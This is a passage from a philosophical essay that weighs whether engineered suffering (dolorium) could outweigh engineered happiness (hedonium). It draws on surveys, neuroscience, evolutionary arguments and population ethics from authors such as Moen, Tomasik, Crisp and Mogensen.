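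Evolution may partly explain why pain is easier to produce than pleasure in animals. An animal that found an easy shortcut to pleasure might stop eating and mating, so natural selection favoured animals that get bored or sated. Animals don't seek shortcuts to pain, so there was no similar pressure to close them off. Someone designing a mind could leave out boredom and satiety.

But suppose the pattern holds for all possible minds. Say that one design in a million produces intense suffering and only one in a trillion produces equally intense happiness. Someone trying designs at random would need a million times as many attempts to find the happy one, but would only have to find it once. Its rarity wouldn't make it harder to copy, just as a printer can copy a sorted deck of cards as easily as a shuffled one, even though far fewer arrangements are sorted. For an owner with galaxies to fill,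 the number of bad designs matters much less than how good the best design is.

The number of designs could still matter indirectly, because the best of many is likely to be better than the best of few. In a crude model, there are a trillion pain designs and a million pleasure designs, and each design's efficiency is a random draw. If high efficiencies become rare exponentially fast, the best pain design will on average be about twice as efficient as the best pleasure design. If the chance of exceeding an efficiency x falls only as 1/x², the ratio is about a thousand. If both groups get close to the same physical ceiling, the ratio is about 1. So a million-to-one advantage in the number of designs could make almost no difference or a very large one, and we don't know which model is closest. A physical ceiling seems the most natural assumption for devices that run on limited energy, but the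 ceiling may differ for pleasure and pain.

Faults could also make suffering easier to produce than happiness. If most faults make a mind suffer, hedonium will need more maintenance than dolorium, and every copy will need it. Suppose 1% of devices are faulty at any time, and each faulty device suffers as much as a working pleasure device enjoys. A galaxy of hedonium then yields 98% of the net happiness it would yield without faults, while a galaxy of dolorium loses no suffering. If preventing the faults takes a tenth of the energy supply, hedonium yields 90%. p rises to about 1.02 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. A much larger effect would require fault rates that a competent owner would be unlikely to tolerate.

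The argument that there are more ways for things to go wrong than right is much stronger where nobody is designing anything, as with wild animals or careless simulations. Suffering of this kind reduces what benign owners achieve, but it doesn't change what is physically possible.

### Whether pleasure and pain share one scale

All of this assumes that pleasures and pains lie on a common scale, which some philosophers dispute. The standard objection is that pleasures have nothing in common for a scale to measure. Being massaged, listening to Rachmaninoff and being in love feel very different, and so do a toothache, guilt and the smell of sour milk.

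Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, accepts that these experiences differ but defends a single scale for them. He argues for dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, rain and birdsong sound nothing alike, yet each has a volume, and volume isn't an extra sound. In the same way, pleasantness isn't a separate ingredient of eating honey. Moen also supports the idea of a continuum with the example of someone who eats slice after slice of bread and finds the first four pleasant, the next two neutral and anything past the seventh unpleasant.

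Moen's view supports Shulman's because it puts pleasure and pain on either side of one neutral point, but it doesn't show that they take the same resources to produce. Temperature is also a single dimension, but nothing can be colder than about 273 degrees Celsius below the freezing point of water, while the surface of the Sun is about 5,500 degrees above it. The hedonic dimension might be just as lopsided. Calculating p also requires knowing how many times further from neutral one experience is than another, and Moen's argument establishes only that experiences can be ranked by how pleasant they are.

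Dimensionalism also affects what hedonium would have to contain. On an older theory that Moen discusses, associated with Jeremy Bentham, every experience comes with a separate hedonic level, like the reading on a thermometer. If that were true, an engineer could perhaps produce the hedonic level without the rest of the experience. Moen rejects the theory partly because someone who jams a finger feels one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation plus a drop in mood. He also points out that we can enjoy chocolate while feeling a pinch, which would require more than one hedonic level at once.

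If pleasure is an aspect of other experiences, then hedonium has to include an experience that is pleasant, such as warmth or sweetness, and producing that experience takes energy too. The psychologist Karl Duncker held that any kind of experience could be pleasant. Moen isn't convinced, and doubts that the feeling of being burned could ever be. This matters for p. If the kinds of experience that take the least energy can only be unpleasant, suffering takes less energy to produce than happiness, and the reverse is true if they can only be pleasant. If any experience can be either, the energy needed for the underlying experience favors neither.

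Moen's main rivals identify pleasure by our attitude towards it. On a typical version, a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants it to continue. Moen thinks this is backwards, since we want pancakes because they taste good. He is probably in the minority, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Bramble, according to whom most philosophers of wellbeing prefer attitudinal theories of sensory pleasure to theories based on how it feels. Attitudinal theories also supply a common scale, because wanting an experience to continue and wanting it to stop can both be stronger or weaker. They make the symmetry more plausible too, since it is hard to see why one wish should take more energy than the other. But comparing the strength of wishes in two different minds is no easier than comparing their pleasures.

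Some evidence from the brain suggests that pleasure and pain don't lie on a single dimension. Shriver notes in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that the unpleasantness of pain depends on different brain areas from the "hedonic hotspots" involved in pleasure. If the two systems are separate, there is less reason to expect them to be equally efficient. This is weak evidence about p, because engineers wouldn't have to keep the brain's layout, and different parts of a brain could still contribute to one dimension of experience.

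Vinding raises the more radical possibility that pleasure is only relief from cravings and discomforts, as some Epicureans held, so the best possible state is the complete absence of disturbance. H would then be zero because there would be no hedonium to make, and even the smallest malevolent share would make the future net negative. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive. Other people introspect and conclude that it is. Moen mentions pleasant surprises, which are hard to explain as relief because they come before we have time to form any desire. A defender of the view could answer that the surprise removed an unnoticed discomfort, but would need independent evidence of that discomfort.

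### What ignorance about p justifies

None of these arguments gives a value for p. The best argument for a p near 1 is that much of what happens in a suffering mind seems to have a counterpart in a happy one, and neither would obviously take more resources to produce. The best arguments for a higher p are that some of these counterparts may be missing and that the maximum intensity of pleasure may be lower than that of pain. The difficulty of designing happy minds and the ease of hurting animals give little reason to think p is high.

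Not knowing of a difference between H and D isn't evidence that they are equal. Two unrelated machines that nobody has tested are unlikely to have exactly the same efficiency. But the expected values of H and D are the same if our ignorance is symmetrical, meaning that for any two rates a and b, we think it just as likely that H is a and D is b as the other way round. In that case, with the other factors at 1 and both rates in a common unit, the expected value of the future is zero at a malevolent share of 50%, just as if p were known to be 1.

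This can hold even for someone who is certain that p isn't 1. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, H is 1 and D is 100, and in the other, H is 100 and D is 1. If malevolent owners hold 2% of resources, the future is worth about −1 in the first case and about +98 in the second. The average is strongly positive, but there is a 50% chance that the future is net negative. If p were known to be 1, a 2% malevolent share could not make the future net negative. Symmetrical ignorance therefore justifies using p = 1 to calculate an expected value, but not to estimate how likely a small malevolent share is to make the future net negative.

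How much a small asymmetry matters depends on its form. If H and D are both 1, the break-even share is 50%. A 10% chance that H is really zero, as it would be if pleasure were only relief, lowers that share to about 47%. A 10% chance that D is really 100, with H still at 1, lowers it from 50% to about 8%. So the possibility that dolorium is far more efficient than we expect matters much more than the possibility that hedonium doesn't work.

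If Knutsson is right that pleasure and pain have no common unit, p has no value, and neither ignorance nor symmetry can give it one. The break-even share could still exist, because it depends only on the product of p and w. One could estimate that product directly by asking how many galaxies of hedonium would make up for one galaxy of dolorium. Knutsson objects that such trades mix a moral question with an engineering one, but the break-even share requires only the combined answer. That answer would still depend on what the two galaxies contain, which is an engineering question.

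## Whether the worst suffering is more intense than the best happiness

The intensity of an experience is how strongly one mind feels it at one moment. The amount of suffering or happiness also depends on how long the experience lasts and how many minds have it. The production ratio, p, compares these amounts per unit of resources, so it could be 1 even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure.

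### When peaks matter to someone who maximises the total

Imagine that running a mind for an hour takes 100 joules, plus some extra energy that depends on the intensity of what the mind feels. Pain and pleasure of equal intensity take equal energy, but pain can reach 500 and pleasure only 50. How much this tenfold difference matters depends on how the extra energy varies with intensity.

| Extra energy for intensity x | Most efficient pain | Most efficient pleasure | p |
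|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| x joules | 500 | 50 | 2.5 |
| x² joules | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If intensity takes no extra energy, someone who wants as much suffering as possible will make every pain as intense as it can be. In the last row, raising the intensity from 10 to 50 produces five times as much suffering but takes 13 times as much energy, so the same energy would produce more suffering if it ran more minds at 10. In that case, neither the suffering maximiser nor the happiness maximiser would choose an intensity near the maximum, so the higher limit for pain makes no difference.

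More generally, if a more intense feeling never takes less energy than a milder one, p lies between 1 and the ratio of the two peaks. We don't know which row of the table is closest to the truth. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) raises the possibility that more intense experiences sometimes correspond to larger cascades of activity in networks of neurons. If so, intensity takes energy, and the first row overstates how much peaks matter.

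### What people say they would trade

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that most of us can't think of any emotional event for which we would accept torture of equal length. That year he also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, about a similar trade. In the survey, described in Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life to anyone who first spends one minute on fire. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% of the 99 respondents said that no number of years would be enough.

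Tomasik lists several reasons to be careful with this result. Some respondents may have distrusted the genie, assumed that their burns would never heal, or not wanted to live longer anyway. The answer options may also have influenced them, since one covered everything from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion. Another problem is that the trade compares extreme pain with ordinary good years. Someone who asks for 15 years wants nearly 8 million minutes of pleasant life for one minute of burning, but that ratio doesn't show how burning compares with the most intense pleasure.

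*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier pilot study in which the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of "similarly intense pleasure". All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody named fewer than 800. In another version, the button gave ten people a minute of pleasure each, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be large enough. Since participants were told that the pain and pleasure were similarly intense, their refusals probably have more to do with reluctance to hurt one person for another's benefit than with how strong pain is.

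Caviola and colleagues asked only whether a world would be better than nothing, without the button. In their first study, which had 474 participants, some imagined 1,000 people, of whom some constantly feel as if they were falling in love and the others as if someone were torturing them. On average, these participants wanted about 76% of the people to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone alternates between the two states, and wanted people to be happy 75% of the time.

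Caviola and colleagues point out that participants may have given these answers either because they thought torture is more intense than falling in love or because they gave more weight to suffering than to equally intense happiness. A second study, with 356 participants, tried to make the intensities equal by using a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column below gives the share of happy people at which the points on this scale would add up to zero.

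| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people wanted | Share at which points cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

The last two rows suggest that participants started from a majority of happy people and adjusted it a little for intensity, rather than adding up points. On the scale, one extremely happy person makes up for 100 mildly unhappy people, yet participants still wanted the happy people to be a majority. And when the scale required 100 mildly happy people for each person in extreme agony, participants accepted four or five. So although the 72% in the first row seems to show that extreme suffering counts about two and a half times as much as extreme happiness, it is not a good measure of how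 intense either feeling is.

An average percentage can also hide very different opinions. If half the participants said 50% and half said 99%, the average would be about 75%, or three to one, a view none of them held. In a summary of two expert evaluations for the Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research, Reinstein called the paper a strong start but relayed requests for medians and graphs of the distribution of answers.

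Most participants were guessing, and better statistics wouldn't fix that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that many people have never experienced extreme suffering and may not understand how bad it can be. A person might also accept a trade at home in front of a computer and reject it under torture. Most people have probably never experienced extreme bliss either, so their answers could be wrong in either direction.

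### How far apart experiences can be

Asking people about experiences they have had can reduce the guessing. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy did this to test their "heavy-tailed valence" hypothesis, which is that human pleasure and pain each span at least a factor of 100 from the mildest to the most intense, with extremes common enough to matter. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

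The survey ran on Mechanical Turk in 2019 and received 110 responses, of which the researchers kept the 97 that seemed serious. Respondents described their two most painful and two most pleasurable experiences and rated each from 0 to 10. They then wrote how many times more intense the top experience in each pair was than the second.

The median respondent rated their most intense pain as twice as intense as their second most intense, and the median ratio for pleasure was also 2. Among the 77 clearest answers, the average ratios were 5.6 for pain and 6.0 for pleasure. If each step doubles the intensity, six or seven steps span a factor of 100, which seems a modest number of steps between a mild ache and the worst pain of someone's life. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution fitted the answers better than a bell curve did.

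Taken at face value, ratings of 10 and 8 for two pains on a scale from 0 to 10 imply that the first was 1.25 times as bad, but over 85% of respondents wrote down a higher ratio than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people spread everyday experiences over most of the scale, which leaves little room at the top for the extremes. Some specialised pain scales avoid this by being logarithmic. On one for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as bad as a 5.

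None of this shows that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure. A person whose two worst pains have intensities of 200 and 100, and whose two best pleasures have intensities of 20 and 10, would answer "twice" to both questions. So would a person whose pain and pleasure numbers were swapped. The survey included a question about which extreme was more intense, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave the comparison of pleasure with pain to a larger study.

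If they are right about the heavy tail, though, ordinary lives are a poor guide to what people can feel. In the heavy-tailed distribution they simulated, the most intense of a million experiences would typically be about ten times as intense as the most intense of a hundred, compared with only about 1.3 times in their bell curve. With a heavy tail, a small sample could therefore miss most of the range of both pleasure and pain.

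The ratios are rough. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy excluded six answers of 100 or more because the respondents may only have meant "much, much more", and others may have exaggerated less obviously. Memory also distorts the comparison, since people tend to forget bad feelings faster than good ones. Asking people at the time doesn't fully solve this, because someone in agony is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. *How to quantify global human suffering?*, a pilot survey by OPIS, an organisation that works to prevent intense suffering, asked people to look back on their suffering. They almost certainly overstated how long much of it had lasted, but they also reported extremes that surveys in the moment may miss.

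### Strong effects and strong feelings

Psychologists have found in many settings that bad things affect people more than good ones do. Shriver cites a study in which participants kept a diary for 56 days and outside raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. Even on days when good and bad events were about equally common, participants reported more negative feeling than positive. Other studies found that hostile exchanges between spouses predicted a marriage's success better than friendly ones did. Shriver concludes that a unit of suffering lowers our well-being by more than a unit of enjoyment raises it.

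The diary study comes closest to measuring feelings, but it compares events that raters considered equally good and bad, not the best and worst feelings a person can have. Most of the other studies measure effects on attention, behaviour or relationships. A moment of fright can change what someone does more than a long contented evening, even if it contains no more feeling. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues, 2026) also discusses the possibility that bad things attract more attention because they are rarer and more varied than good ones, rather than because they are bad. If so, people would pay more attention to good things in a world where those were the rare ones.

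Shriver also argues from neuroscience that pleasure can occur without a desire for it to continue, whereas suffering always comes with a desire for it to stop. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar, but lost their motivation to consume it. Rats on amphetamines frantically pressed a lever for sugar pellets that they seemed to enjoy no more than before. People with a history of addiction preferred solutions with a trace of morphine to plain saline, though they reported no extra pleasure. Suffering doesn't seem to separate from desire in this way. People with damage to a brain region called the insula may report feeling pain yet show no aversion to it, which suggests that the unpleasantness and the wish to escape disappear together.

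This contrast is partly a matter of definition. Shriver counts a pain as suffering only if it bothers the person who has it. If we counted a pleasure as enjoyment only if the person wanted more of it, enjoyment would be inseparable from desire too. Even if suffering is more closely connected to desire, that wouldn't make it more intense.

The experiments matter more for what they imply about trade-offs. If wanting and enjoying can occur separately, then what people would give up or endure for an experience is an unreliable measure of how good it feels. Someone who wouldn't endure much pain for a moment of bliss may be underrating the bliss.

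### Why evolution would favour strong pain

Shulman's evolutionary explanation gives a reason to expect animals to feel pain more strongly than pleasure. If a predator kills an animal that would otherwise have had ten more offspring, the animal loses all ten within seconds, while no single mating, meal or victory over a rival gains it nearly as many. If the intensity of a feeling were proportional to the number of offspring gained or lost, and one mating produced one offspring, the pain of a deadly bite would be ten times as intense as the pleasure of mating.

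One could object that an animal can also gain a lot, since a dominant male might exceed the average number of offspring by more than an animal with none falls short of it. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that having so many offspring takes continual effort, while dying takes only one event. Feelings guide an animal from moment to moment, so what matters is how much a single event can change.

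The environment also affects how uneven the stakes are. In Freyer and colleagues' mathematical model, an animal encounters things one at a time, and a thing is bad if contact with it lowers the animal's chance of survival compared with avoiding it. If an animal that avoids contact has an 80% chance of surviving, a good encounter can add at most 20 percentage points, while a bad one can take away up to 80. But if its chance is only 20%, perhaps because it is starving, a good encounter can add up to 80 points and a bad one can take away only 20, so finding food is more urgent than avoiding danger.

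According to Freyer and colleagues' model, repeated encounters can amplify an existing advantage of attending to bad things, but they can't create one. This clarifies the popular argument that danger matters more because an animal has to survive every day, and no success today can make up for dying tomorrow. The model concerns how much effort an animal should put into noticing good and bad things, so it supports the evolutionary explanation of intense pain only if the intensity of feelings follows the same stakes.

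Natural selection may have limited how intense pain and pleasure are in animals. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss the argument that intense sensations use energy, so evolution would have made them only strong enough to get an animal to act. If so, the worst pain and the best pleasure in today's animals could both be far below what is physically possible.

### What the explanation implies for designed minds

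A designed mind need not inherit this imbalance, so Shulman sees no problem with the idea of pleasures much more intense than ours. If evolution would have produced intense pain in any case, we learn little about the physical limits by finding it in animals. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the limits for pain and pleasure are the same and that the limit for pain is ten times as high. Suppose also that evolution had a 90% chance of producing animals with stronger pains than pleasures if the limits are the same, and a 99% chance if the limit for pain is higher. Observing such animals should then raise this person's confidence in the higher limit for pain from 50% to only about 52%. But the evolutionary explanation doesn't give them a reason to believe that the limits are equal, either.

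Defenders of symmetry say that we shouldn't draw conclusions from our narrow range of experience, because we are far from the greatest possible pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that we are also far from the worst possible suffering, and that it isn't clear which is further away.

Its other reply is that competition may recreate the imbalance that evolution produced. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help future beings compete, and designers might create some of those beings to be as strongly motivated as possible. This is a good reason to worry about a competitive future, since even owners who wish nobody harm might create workers with an overwhelming fear of failure. The resulting suffering would lower the average value that benign owners produce. But it wouldn't change the physical limits on how intense suffering and happiness can be, and an owner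 with secure control of a galaxy could fill it with hedonium that never had to compete.

### Pleasure as the absence of lack

If pleasure were only relief from suffering, the worst suffering would be more intense than the best happiness, because there would be no positive states. This view of pleasure has some support from a theory of motivation in which felt needs drive everything an animal does. On this theory, an animal eats to get rid of hunger and runs to get rid of fear. Fear may be stronger than hunger because more is at stake, but the theory doesn't require any state better than having no unmet needs.

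The Center for Reducing Suffering attributes views broadly like the Epicurean one to the philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and Eduard von Hartmann. On such views, no experience would rank above zero on a scale from −100 to +100. A person who sits quietly and wants nothing would be at zero, the highest point, and agony would have no positive counterpart.

Shriver rejects the Epicurean view that pleasure is relief from pain, because pleasure and the unpleasantness of pain depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to an area called the ventral pallidum, for example, can leave people unable to feel pleasure. But pleasure could still be relief even if a separate mechanism produces it, just as a car's brakes are separate from its engine but can only slow the car to a stop. Shriver acknowledges that the anatomical version of the view may not be the most interesting one.

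People who have experienced ecstasy often describe it as much more than relief. Bertrand Russell wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Forethought quotes both and suspects that they were exaggerating. If Dostoevsky meant five seconds, he valued each second of bliss as much as about 63 million seconds of life. Someone who would burn for a minute in return for 15 good years accepts about 8 million seconds of good life for each second of burning. People clearly make extreme statements about pleasure as well as pain, though these figures don't show that bliss is eight times as intense as burning.

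A defender of the relief view could again appeal to unnoticed discomforts, and say that ecstasy is what it feels like when they all stop. Thisdell has felt bliss during deep meditation, on MDMA and in laughing fits, but these experiences didn't persuade him that pleasure is a positive. Russell's willingness to sacrifice years of life might also show how much he wanted the experience rather than how good it felt, and Shriver's evidence suggests that these are different. Still, the relief view implies that Russell in his ecstasy was no better off than someone calmly content, and his description is at least some evidence against that.

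Given this disagreement, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that one could give some weight to each of the main views about pleasure. These range roughly from symmetry to a large imbalance on the side of suffering, so combining them gives suffering more weight than pleasure. This result depends on which views one includes. Forethought wonders how intense good experiences could become in minds more complex and powerful than ours. If such minds could enjoy more than they could suffer, the imbalance would be reversed. Few philosophers have defended this possibility, but that isn't much evidence against it.

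### How much animals can tell us

Evidence from animals is most relevant to minds that closely resemble theirs. An owner who runs unmodified emulations of human brains would get human pains and pleasures, with whatever imbalance evolution gave them. An emulation probably uses about the same energy in agony as in bliss, as in the first row of the energy table, so the relative intensity of the two extremes would matter a great deal. If the worst human pain is ten times as intense as the best human pleasure, and each side runs emulations at its preferred extreme, malevolent owners would produce ten times as much suffering per joule as benign owners produce happiness. If equal amounts of suffering and happiness have equal moral weight, the break-even share would then be about 9%, even if the physical limits for pain and pleasure were the same.

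Animals also show that matter can produce pain at least as intense as that of burning alive and pleasure at least as intense as whatever Dostoevsky felt. A designer could try to intensify either, but how far they could go would depend on what makes a feeling intense.

Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's observation that pain and pleasure both make it hard to think about anything else. If intensity is how completely a feeling takes over a mind, the limits of pain and pleasure within any one mind would be equal, because neither can take over more than all of it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy instead imagine counting just noticeable differences, from a neutral state up to the point where more pain or more pleasure makes no difference. If the number of steps measures intensity, the two limits could easily differ, and the counts could also differ between a human brain and hardware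 designed to feel as much as possible.

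## Whether suffering should count for more than equal happiness

Setting p and u to 1 isolates the effect of w, the moral weight of suffering. Malevolent owners then produce as much suffering per star as benign owners produce happiness, so the harm ratio is w and the break-even share is 1 / (1 + w).

| Position | Moral weight (w) | Break-even share (m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 50% |
| Fixed extra weight | 10 | 9% |
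| Fixed extra weight | 100 | 1% |
| Lexical: no happiness outweighs suffering above some severity | no finite number | effectively zero |
| Minimalist: happiness has no positive value of its own | no finite number | zero |

Lexical views compare outcomes first by how much severe suffering they contain, and consider happiness only when that amount is equal. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

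### A fixed extra weight

Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), calls a view "weak" negative utilitarianism if enough happiness can make up for any suffering, but only when there is more happiness than suffering. Knutsson applies the label to any w above 1. Most people may hold a mild version of this view. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, surveys by Caviola and colleagues generally found that people weigh suffering somewhat more than happiness. Taken at face value, these findings imply a w somewhat above 1 and a break-even share somewhat below 50%.

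The view doesn't limit w to 10 or 100. If w were 20 billion, one malevolent galaxy would cancel the happiness in all the others, and if w were 10²², one star would be enough. In a finite universe, a sufficiently large fixed weight has almost the same result as a lexical view.

Ord thinks the weak view may be incoherent, because it needs a common scale for happiness and suffering before it can give suffering extra weight, and he can think of only two candidates. If the scale measures how morally good or bad an experience is, a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so the weight on suffering, w, is 1. If the scale measures how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing, w can exceed 1, but the view then implies that some trades that benefit everyone are bad. Suppose w is 10 and each person would gladly accept 5 units of suffering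 to get 10 units of happiness. The trade leaves each person 5 units better off, but its value under the view is 10 − 50 = −40 per person.

In a video, Benthamite proposes a third scale. One unit of happiness is what the happiest possible brain made from a fixed number of elementary particles would feel, and one unit of suffering is what the most miserable possible brain made from the same number would feel. This gives a meaning to "one unit of suffering is worth two of happiness". But it sets p at 1 by definition, at least for particles, so any difference in how much the two brains can feel has to be counted in w. Someone with no special concern for suffering would then have a w of 10 if they believed that the worst brain feels ten times as much as the best. Commenters added that the exchange rate might depend on the number of particles. The scale still works for calculating m*, which depends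 only on the product of p and w.

Another way to answer Ord is to apply the extra weight to whole lives instead of experiences. A person with 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering then has a life worth +5, and only lives that are bad overall count w times. This makes little difference to m* in a divided universe, because the victims of malevolent owners get none of the happiness that benign owners produce. Their lives are therefore bad overall, and the full weight applies.

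### Agony that no happiness can cancel

Tomasik begins with "necklacing", a practice from South Africa in the 1980s in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it on fire. The victim could take 20 minutes to die. Tomasik claims that no happiness makes up for such agony, even happiness of equal intensity. He doesn't claim that the agony must be stronger than any possible bliss.

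His argument has roughly three premises. First, a person in extreme agony would give up all future happiness to make it stop. Second, if they agreed to the agony beforehand, while calm, that agreement doesn't bind them once they are in agony and reject it. Third, when a person's judgements at different moments conflict, no impartial standpoint can settle the matter, so one has to choose between them, and one should choose the judgement made in agony.

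The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which could be reversed. One could instead side with someone in extreme bliss who would accept any later suffering to prolong it. A universe with both hedonium and dolorium would contain moments of both kinds, so the two rules would imply opposite judgments of it whatever the malevolent share. Tomasik grants that the reversed view is consistent but rejects it because it doesn't fit his moral feelings. He thinks those feelings probably come from the biology that makes bad feelings stronger than good ones, and he concludes that there is no right answer.

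Tomasik also imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss about equally intense. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it. Refusing requires only a w above 2, which puts the break-even share below a third. In a comment on *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a 2021 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, he objects to torturing one person to create a thousand blissful people, which would put w above 1,000 and m* below 0.1%. A lexical view requires refusing however much bliss is offered, but he begins to doubt that he should refuse a minute of torture for a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years of bliss, partly because he may be failing to grasp the number. He therefore gives some credence to a weak view with an astronomical w. He expects such a view to be as gloomy in practice as the lexical one, since he doesn't think the far future will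 contain vastly less torture than bliss.

### Crisp's case for pessimism

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether it would be bad overall if an asteroid destroyed all sentient life on Earth and made its return impossible. Continued life on Earth would include billions of hours of extreme agony from illness, accidents and torture, and Crisp suggests that no amount of happiness could make this worthwhile. He then reduces the suffering to a single hour of severe torture by electric shock, and finds it as reasonable to say that no amount of happiness can counterbalance that hour as to say that some amount can. He thinks the same holds if we add friendship, knowledge, achievement and beauty to the happiness.

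The first argument for this is an analogy. Some people think that no number of cold lemonades is as valuable as reading a Jane Austen novel, or that no number of years with a sore hangnail is as bad as a year of agony. If one good can outweigh any amount of lesser goods, and one bad can outweigh any amount of lesser bads, it would be odd to rule out a bad that no amount of good can outweigh.

Crisp's second argument is that most people who deny the claim have never been tortured. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found she could remember that she had been in pain but couldn't recall the pain itself. So even people who have been through agony may later underrate it. This gives comfortable people a good reason to distrust their own estimates of w, but it doesn't show that the correct estimate is infinite. Our descendants may also enjoy pleasures that we can't imagine.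 Crisp replies that the future may hold unimaginable horrors too, so the two unknowns cancel.

Dividing the hour of torture into separate seconds raises a harder problem. Suppose someone could live happily for as long as they liked, except for 3,600 seconds of torture scattered over a vast stretch of time. Choosing death instead seems like a mistake, even though the torture totals an hour. Crisp answers that a lexical view may have to treat the two cases alike, and that people who see a difference aren't grasping the sum. He also notes that torture includes dread and despair, which one can appreciate only over a longer period. If that second answer is right, it matters a great deal how malevolent owners use their resources. An owner who tortured a single mind for an hour would cross the threshold, while one who made a trillion minds suffer for one second each might not.

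Crisp claims only that pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism or agnosticism. He allows that there could be a case for a good so great that it outweighs any bad, though he finds this less plausible than the claim that some torture is so bad that no good can outweigh it. These claims can't both be true, because the great good would then outweigh the torture.

### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical conclusion from premises that don't state it. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, but uses the argument to find out what one must give up to avoid it. The argument concerns whole lives, and compares tortured lives with "lousy" ones, which fall just short of being worth living.

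Three of the premises are about the structure of value. Any two populations are comparable, so that one is better or they are equally good (completeness). If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity). And adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is better (separability). The other two are moral:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
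- For any group of happy lives, there is some number of lousy lives that would make it worse to add both groups than to add nobody.

The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of lousy lives. By separability, we could then replace ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with k lousy lives, and never make things better. Ten billion tortured lives would therefore be at least as good as 10 billion × k lousy lives, which contradicts the first moral premise.

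However large and blissful a happy population is, the second moral premise implies that adding it along with enough lousy lives is worse than adding nobody. Replacing those lousy lives with one tortured life makes things even worse. So adding the happy population and one tortured life is worse than adding nobody, and the break-even share is effectively zero.

Giving up completeness doesn't help much, because the remaining premises still imply that no happy population makes up for ten billion tortured lives. Mogensen cites an estimate that the future will contain 10²⁸ people, of whom ten billion would be one in 10¹⁸.

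One could deny the first moral premise and accept that ten billion long lives of agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Many people find that repugnant, but it follows from adding up welfare. Denying the premise may be the natural choice for someone who holds a linear view with a finite w. Someone who instead says that neither population is better must give up completeness, and still can't say that a happy future with enough tortured lives is better than nothing.

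The last option is to deny the second moral premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life has two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. In its simplest form, the theory adds up the first scores and uses the second only to break ties. Lousy lives have a first score of zero, so no number of them can outweigh a life with a positive first score.

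If tortured lives have negative first scores, enough deeply good lives can make up for them, and m* is above zero again. But if pure pleasure without autonomy or meaning has a first score of zero, owners who make only hedonium cannot make up for even one tortured life, however much they make.

Mogensen thinks the main problem with the lexical conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable. Magnus Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, that the conclusion compares tortured lives only with happy ones. Someone who accepts it can also believe that murder, violated rights and frustrated preferences are very bad, so a violent extinction might be worse than survival. Humanity might also prevent more agony than it causes, for instance among wild animals. These are good replies about extinction, but they don't raise m*,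 because m* involves a comparison with a universe in which nobody ever existed and so nobody had to die.

### Small steps and sharp thresholds

If no amount of happiness can outweigh agony but some amount can outweigh a hangnail, there must be a point between them where this changes. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a headache with 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches with 99,999 units each would presumably be worse than that one, and 25 headaches with 99,998 units each would be worse still. Continuing down to ordinary headaches with 100 units each takes 99,900 steps. If every step is sound, some number of ordinary headaches is worse than the first headache. And if enough happiness can outweigh any number of ordinary headaches, it can outweigh agony too.

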